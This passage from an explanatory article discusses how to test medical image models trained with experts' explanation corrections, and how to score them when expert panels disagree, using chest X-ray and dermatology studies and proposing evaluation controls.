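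The 22.1-point loss with influence functions is a different problem. Its standard deviation over five runs was 39.6 points, so accuracy probably fell to chance in some runs and didn't drop in others. The researchers had chosen a very strong penalty because it worked well with correct masks. A hospital using this method would risk making its model useless if someone marked an explanation carelessly.

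Gradient penalties and counterexamples came closest to passing the check, with small changes that were well within the variation between runs.

Friedrich and colleagues' figures show incomplete masks working nearly as well as correct ones for only some methods, although they describe this as true of every method. Half masks worked well with the gradient penalty, perhaps because this kind of network applies the same filters across the whole image and can't easily ignore the top of a square while using the bottom. Half masks helped little with counterexamples, because half of the square remained in each copy and its shade still indicated the label. HINT gained 21 points on the clothing images from half masks and nothing from complete ones, so its results there may depend more on its settings than on mask quality.

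HINT had also failed an earlier check by Shrestha and colleagues, which used random regions. They also looked at which parts of a photograph the network relied on when it answered questions correctly. Training on regions people had marked brought it closer to the relevant parts of the image than training on random regions did. But in 70% of its correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

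### Few corrections, and late ones

In the main benchmark, every training image came with a mask. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied masks for only a random sample of images, the gradient penalty needed just a few dozen masks to overcome the effect of the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that drawing boxes on 1% of the images significantly improved how well a model's explanations focused on the right object, and that boxes on 10% gave gains similar to boxes on all of them. Boxes up to 50% too large could still work. However, these results measure the explanations that the training was designed to change, so part of the gain could come from overfitting to the explainer.

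A hospital often discovers a shortcut only after training a model. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this by training networks for 50 passes through the data before applying the correction. The networks recovered with four of the six methods, but not with contextual decomposition or influence functions. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell sharply before it rose, so a developer who checked too early might have abandoned a correction that was about to work.

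### What the benchmarks leave untested

The program that planted the squares in the decoy datasets also recorded their positions, and the masks came from that record. The benchmark therefore tests only the last step of the training loop, in which a network learns from a correct mask.

The experiment also had only one simulated user, so it could not test disagreement between users. Even the meaningless masks don't imitate a dispute, because they cover parts of the image that no expert would care about, whereas two radiologists who disagree about a faint line are disagreeing about possible evidence. Researchers could easily study disputes by having one simulated user mark the grey square and another mark part of the digit, then varying how many cases each reviews.

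Finally, the planted squares and coloured patches can be cut out of the image, unlike many medical shortcuts. Müller and Berens used chest X-rays in which the shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs was the patient's sex, which no mask can separate from the chest. They found that methods for separating information about sex from information about fluid inside the network worked best when combined with rebalancing the training data, but they did not test user corrections.

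For shortcuts like this, Bender and colleagues propose *feedback accuracy*, the share of their generator's edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as changing the true class. It doesn't require a mask or images without the shortcut, but two experts who disagree about the edits would give the same model different scores.

### Controls for a sound study

The six-method benchmark included meaningless masks and explanation methods not used in training, but it did not compare corrections with other uses of an expert's time. A study that aims to show that experts' corrections improve a model should have at least these controls:

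- A comparison group gives only labels, for the same cost. If correcting an explanation takes three times as long as labelling an image, 100 corrections should compete with 300 new labels. Some of those labels should be for cases where the shortcut and the disease conflict.
- Another group trains with random masks of the same number and size as the real ones. The researchers should tune the penalty separately for this group, because a setting chosen for correct masks may be unsuitable for random ones.
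- A simple remedy without masks, such as rebalancing the data or leaving out the affected images, shows whether the experts' marks were necessary.
- An explanation method that training did not use measures the change in the model's reasons. That method needs its own check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* retrained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some of the resulting maps still traced the digit convincingly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) concludes that a method whose maps do not respond to such shuffling cannot explain what a model has learned about the labels.
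- The researchers also hide or alter the marked region and measure how far the prediction changes.
- They choose all settings without using the test images, repeat the training several times, and report accuracy for each group on both training and test data.
- At least two experts mark the same images independently, and the researchers train a model on each expert's masks. If the two models differ more than repeated runs with one expert's masks do, the result depends on who made the corrections.

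## Testing a model when there is no agreed answer

Many medical test cases have no agreed answer, unlike the digits in decoy datasets. Developers often have several experts label each case and treat the majority's answer as correct. The model's accuracy is then the share of cases on which it agrees with that panel, though another panel might have answered differently. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two panels of three dermatologists agreed on the most likely condition only 71% of the time, so a model that copied the first panel perfectly would score 71% against the second.

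### How high an expert can score

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, calculate what score an expert should expect on such a test. Suppose a doctor has a probability *p* of giving the majority's answer on each case. If three out of five panel members chose that answer, *p* is about 0.6. The doctor's expected accuracy is simply *p*, and the chance of matching the majority on at least *r* of *N* cases is the same as the chance of at least *r* heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin:

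P(score ≥ r) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = r to k = N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *N*.

| Probability of matching the majority | Expected accuracy | Chance of at least 80 out of 100 | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing between two answers) | 50% | Less than one in a billion | 5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.000016 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 90% | More than 0.99 | 93% |

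A doctor who scores 60% on a set of disputed cases may therefore be as good as the doctors who set the reference. The table also shows why it is hard to tell experts from guessers using disputed cases. At a *p* of 0.9, an expert should beat a guesser by 40 percentage points, but at 0.6 the expected lead is only 10.

The calculation assumes that the doctor's answers are independent of the panel's and that each case is independent of the others. Real differences of opinion are often more systematic. Suppose 60% of radiologists always read a certain kind of faint line as a collapsed lung and 40% never do. On 100 X-rays with such a line, radiologists still match the majority's answer 60% of the time on average, but those in the majority score 100 and the rest score 0. The calculation still gives the right expected accuracy in this case, but its figure of 0.000016 is wrong.

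*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), a study from another field, gives some evidence that experts' errors are not independent. Ten experts chose between pairs of material structures, and an "error" was a vote against the structure that a numerical score ranked higher. If two experts make errors independently at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the pairs. The actual disagreement was lower than this for 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, which suggests that they shared a criterion. But comparisons that are hard for everyone could produce the same pattern, and the researchers could match comparisons only on the part of difficulty they could measure.

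The panel's votes also give a rough estimate of *p*. If five people voted by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, and the majority's share of the votes would average 69%.

Some scores look even worse when the disease is rare. Suppose the majority diagnoses a disease in 10 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor matches the majority 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. The doctor finds 9 of the 10 but also diagnoses the disease in 99 of the other 990. Accuracy is 90%, but F1 is only 0.15. In practice, F1 is likely to be higher, because doctors usually agree on clearly healthy patients more than 90% of the time.

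### Results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues applied this reasoning to 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference for each finding, and scored three other radiologists and three general-purpose AI models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) against it. The table shows the results for support devices, such as tubes and wires.

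| Reference radiologists who agreed | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| All X-rays | 500 | 93% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The gap in accuracy was 26 points where the reference radiologists all agreed and 5 points where they split three to two. Gemini 3 had a slightly higher F1 than the radiologists on the split X-rays, but it achieved this by reporting devices very readily. A program that answered "device" for all 50 of those X-rays would have had an F1 of 0.73, which is also higher than the radiologists' score.

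Other findings followed a similar pattern. On the split X-rays, the F1 gap averaged close to zero across findings and models. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the reference was unanimous and 63% where it was split, close to the predicted 100% and 60%.

An overall score can hide these differences. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists' overall F1 was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66, but on the unanimous X-rays the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. However, only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the results for support devices are much better evidence.

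The gap also narrows in dermatology, though it does not always close. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports how often the correct condition was among the top three answers. On photographs taken by clinicians, dermatologists scored 92% and an AI system 82% when a panel was unanimous, but 62% and 63% when the panel disagreed completely. On photographs taken by patients, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 points to 11.

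Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the overall score is below about 80%. The report should also give the number of cases at each level, the share that are positive and the number of experts who labelled each case. This kind of report isn't possible for a dataset with only one label per case. An adjudicator's decision doesn't count as full agreement either, because another adjudicator might have decided differently.

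High scores on cases where all the experts agree show that a model can match their shared judgment, but not whether a user's correction about a disputed sign, such as a faint line, made the model better or worse.

### Scoring against several possible answers

Stutz and colleagues keep the disputed cases, treat the true answer to each as uncertain, and average the model's score over the possible answers. They tested this method on skin photographs from the project behind the 2019 study, in which dermatologists ranked the conditions they considered possible.

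Suppose three dermatologists examine a red spot. It could be a hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels), a melanoma or a mole.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | None |
| 2 | Melanoma | None | None |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Mole | Melanoma |

A diagnosis gets 1 point from each expert who ranks it first, 1/2 from each who ranks it second and 1/3 from each who ranks it third. Hemangioma gets 2 points, melanoma 1.83 and mole 0.5, or 46%, 42% and 12% of the total. An ordinary evaluation would count only hemangioma as correct, although melanoma scores nearly as high and is much more dangerous to miss.

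Stutz and colleagues treat these percentages as an estimate from a few opinions. Their program randomly draws 1,000 sets of percentages around the estimate. The sets vary more if the developer trusts the dermatologists less. In each draw, the condition with the highest percentage counts as correct. If hemangioma comes first in 550 draws, melanoma in 430 and mole in 20, a model that answers "hemangioma" scores 0.55 on this case and one that answers "melanoma" scores 0.43.

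In a real case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma and melanoma. Two models each listed three conditions, and both included hemangioma, but only Model B included melanoma. A statistical method used the dermatologists' rankings to generate random draws of the correct answer. Model A's list contained the drawn answer 52% of the time and Model B's 99%. If hemangioma had been the only accepted answer, both models would have scored 100%. A second statistical method gave scores of 70% and 100%, so the result also depends on the method.

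With a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of the cases had significant uncertainty about which condition came first. A model's overall accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between its best and worst draws. A draw that lowers the old model's score will often lower the new model's too, so a developer should score both on the same draws to find out whether a correction helped.

The method treats the dermatologists' opinions as independent, so adding experts who share a mistake makes the wrong answer look more certain. Averaging can also hide the effect of a correction. If two schools of thought are equally likely to be right about every faint line, a model that always agrees with one school scores 0.5, whichever school that is. A correction could therefore move the model from one school to the other without changing its score.

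Lionetti and colleagues also score models against uncertain labels, but without random draws. They adapt the AUC so that an image that six out of ten experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. For each pair of images, the credit is the positive share of the image the model ranks higher, multiplied by the negative share of the other. If the positive shares are 0.6 and 0.2, the model gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for ranking the first image higher and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the opposite order. If the experts unanimously call one image positive and the other negative, the credits are 1 and 0, so mistakes on disputed images lower the score less.

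Lionetti and colleagues rescored ten chest X-ray models from a public leaderboard this way on five findings, and the model with the highest AUC changed for two of them. For an enlarged heart, the leader fell to sixth place. But its new score was 0.832 and the new leader's was 0.836, so the clearer lesson is that such small differences are a poor basis for choosing a model. The team describes the method as accounting for annotators' confidence, but in these tests "confidence" meant the share of votes, not how sure each expert felt.

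### Comparing the model with individual experts

In 2020, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed judging a model by how much it disagrees with experts compared with how much they disagree with each other. In its simplest form, the idea is

discrepancy ratio = (average disagreement between the model and an expert) / (average disagreement between two experts)

If the model disagrees with each radiologist on 15% of cases and the radiologists disagree with each other on 20%, the ratio of these two rates is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the experts than they are to one another. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a related ratio based on agreement, where a score above 1 is good.

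Daks and colleagues report that on two medical imaging tasks, their models did better by this measure than the best human experts. But a model can get a low ratio just by giving the usual answer. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each expert independently departs from the usual answer on 20% of cases. Two experts then disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. A model that always gives the usual answer disagrees with each expert on only 20%, so its ratio is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63, even if the usual answer is wrong.

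Another approach is to test a person and a model against the same reference. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, used 78 cases, each with diagnoses from three dermatologists. They left out one dermatologist at a time, combined the diagnoses of the other two into a reference, and scored the omitted dermatologist and three inexpensive AI models against it.

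The dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the reference's top diagnosis 28.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's matched it 29.1%. On a looser test, which counted a match if any listed diagnosis appeared on either colleague's list, the dermatologist scored 74.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 68.4%. The near tie on the stricter test is weak evidence of equal skill, because the dermatologists rarely matched each other. The cases were also harder than average, and Dolphin and Knowles had to infer which dermatologist had given which diagnosis.

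### When the same expert corrects the model and sets the test

In explanatory interactive learning, a hospital might ask the same radiologist to correct the model and label the test images. Suppose Radiologists A and B agree on 400 of 500 test X-rays and give opposite answers on the other 100. Before correction, the model gives each radiologist's answer on 50 of those 100. After Radiologist A corrects the model's explanations, it gives A's answer on 85.

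| Test X-rays and reference | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 agreed X-rays | 90% | 90% |
| 100 disputed X-rays, A's labels | 50% | 85% |
| 100 disputed X-rays, B's labels | 50% | 15% |
| All 500, A's labels | 82% | 89% |
| All 500, B's labels | 82% | 75% |

The hospital will report that the corrections raised accuracy by seven points if it tests the model only against A's labels, or lowered it by seven points if it tests only against B's. The model has learned to imitate A on the disputed X-rays, and neither score shows whether A is right. Testing on new images won't show this either if A labels those too.

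Scoring human experts against reference labels they helped set can also distort their comparison with a model. Elangovan and colleagues analysed about 200,000 German mammogram screenings. They had no labels from an additional doctor, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels used to set the reference. Where the doctors had agreed, the simulated doctor was certain to score a perfect 1.00, because any label picked would match the reference.

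One precaution is to keep a separate set of labels for testing. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) describes a set of adjudicated cases used only for evaluation. When a model is trained on corrections, the people who label the test cases also need to be different from those who corrected the model.

### Keeping some experts out of the loop

The design below combines these methods to test a model before and after correction. It is an inference from the studies above, not a procedure taken from any of them. For a hospital with six radiologists, it would work as follows:

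1. Randomly choose two radiologists to correct the model. The other four don't see the model's explanations or the corrections.
2. Have all six label the test X-rays separately, before the corrections begin and without seeing the model's answers or each other's.
3. Score the original and corrected models against each radiologist's labels.
4. Report the results separately for X-rays on which the four outside radiologists all agree, split three to one, or split evenly.
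5. Leave out each outside radiologist in turn, and compare that person and the model with the remaining three.
6. Repeat the training with a different pair as correctors, to see whether the result depends on who corrects the model.

If the corrected model scores higher against all four outside radiologists on the X-rays they agree about, the corrections probably taught it something that radiologists generally accept, such as not to rely on a chest drain. Tests with the drain hidden or its relation to the disease reversed could confirm this. If the score rises only against the two correctors, the model has probably learned to imitate them. If it rises against some of the outside radiologists and falls against others, this suggests that the model has learned one side's view in a dispute.

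When the outside radiologists split evenly, there is no majority to score the model against. The hospital can still report whose answer the model gives and whether the corrections changed that answer.

The hospital could also ask the outside radiologists to judge explanations from the original and corrected models, shown in random order without revealing which model produced each. This would test whether other experts find the corrected model's reasons better, but not whether the explanations are faithful.

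The main practical difficulty is that few cases are disputed. Only 50 of the 500 Stanford X-rays had a three-to-two split about support devices. An accuracy of 50% on 50 cases has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 labels can give reproducible results if the number of cases and the number of people labeling each case are balanced to suit the measure. It recommends more people per case to capture the variation in opinion. If four outside radiologists labeled each X-ray, 1,000 labels would cover 250 X-rays.

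Hospitals shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence to find disputed cases. In Dolphin and Knowles' study, the three AI models' confidence in their first diagnoses barely correlated with the dermatologists' own confidence (0.05 to 0.18).

Outside experts may also share the correctors' mistakes, especially if they trained at the same hospital. Including some who trained elsewhere would reduce this risk.

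### Checking against later outcomes

Later evidence can sometimes show which expert was right. A CT scan the next day might show whether a faint line on an X-ray was the edge of a collapsed lung, and a biopsy might show whether a spot was a melanoma. The hospital should score the model against this evidence as well as each radiologist's labels, and include disputed cases wherever the evidence exists.

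Even strong agreement among experts can't replace such evidence. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that neural networks consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on a control group but 0.08 on these images. Their agreement with each other fell much less, from 0.46 to 0.28. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, but the dermatologists may often have agreed on an answer that differed from the recorded one.

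Testing a model against patients' outcomes also has problems. Doctors usually biopsy only the spots that worry them, so a test based on biopsies leaves out cancers nobody suspected. Pathologists also disagree about biopsies, particularly in borderline cases. Survival is easier to establish, but it depends on treatment. If a model correctly detects a collapsed lung and a doctor treats it in time, the patient's survival doesn't make the warning a false alarm. The intensive-care study had a similar weakness, because it counted patients as stable only if they left alive.

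Different tests can also contradict each other. Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. According to *The problem with the ‘truth’*, imaging, surgery and tissue samples often give different findings about it. The paper suggests recording the likelihood of disease instead of forcing a yes-or-no label. A developer could also score the corrected model against each test separately, which would show whether the corrections brought it closer to the surgeon's findings or only to another reading of the same scan.
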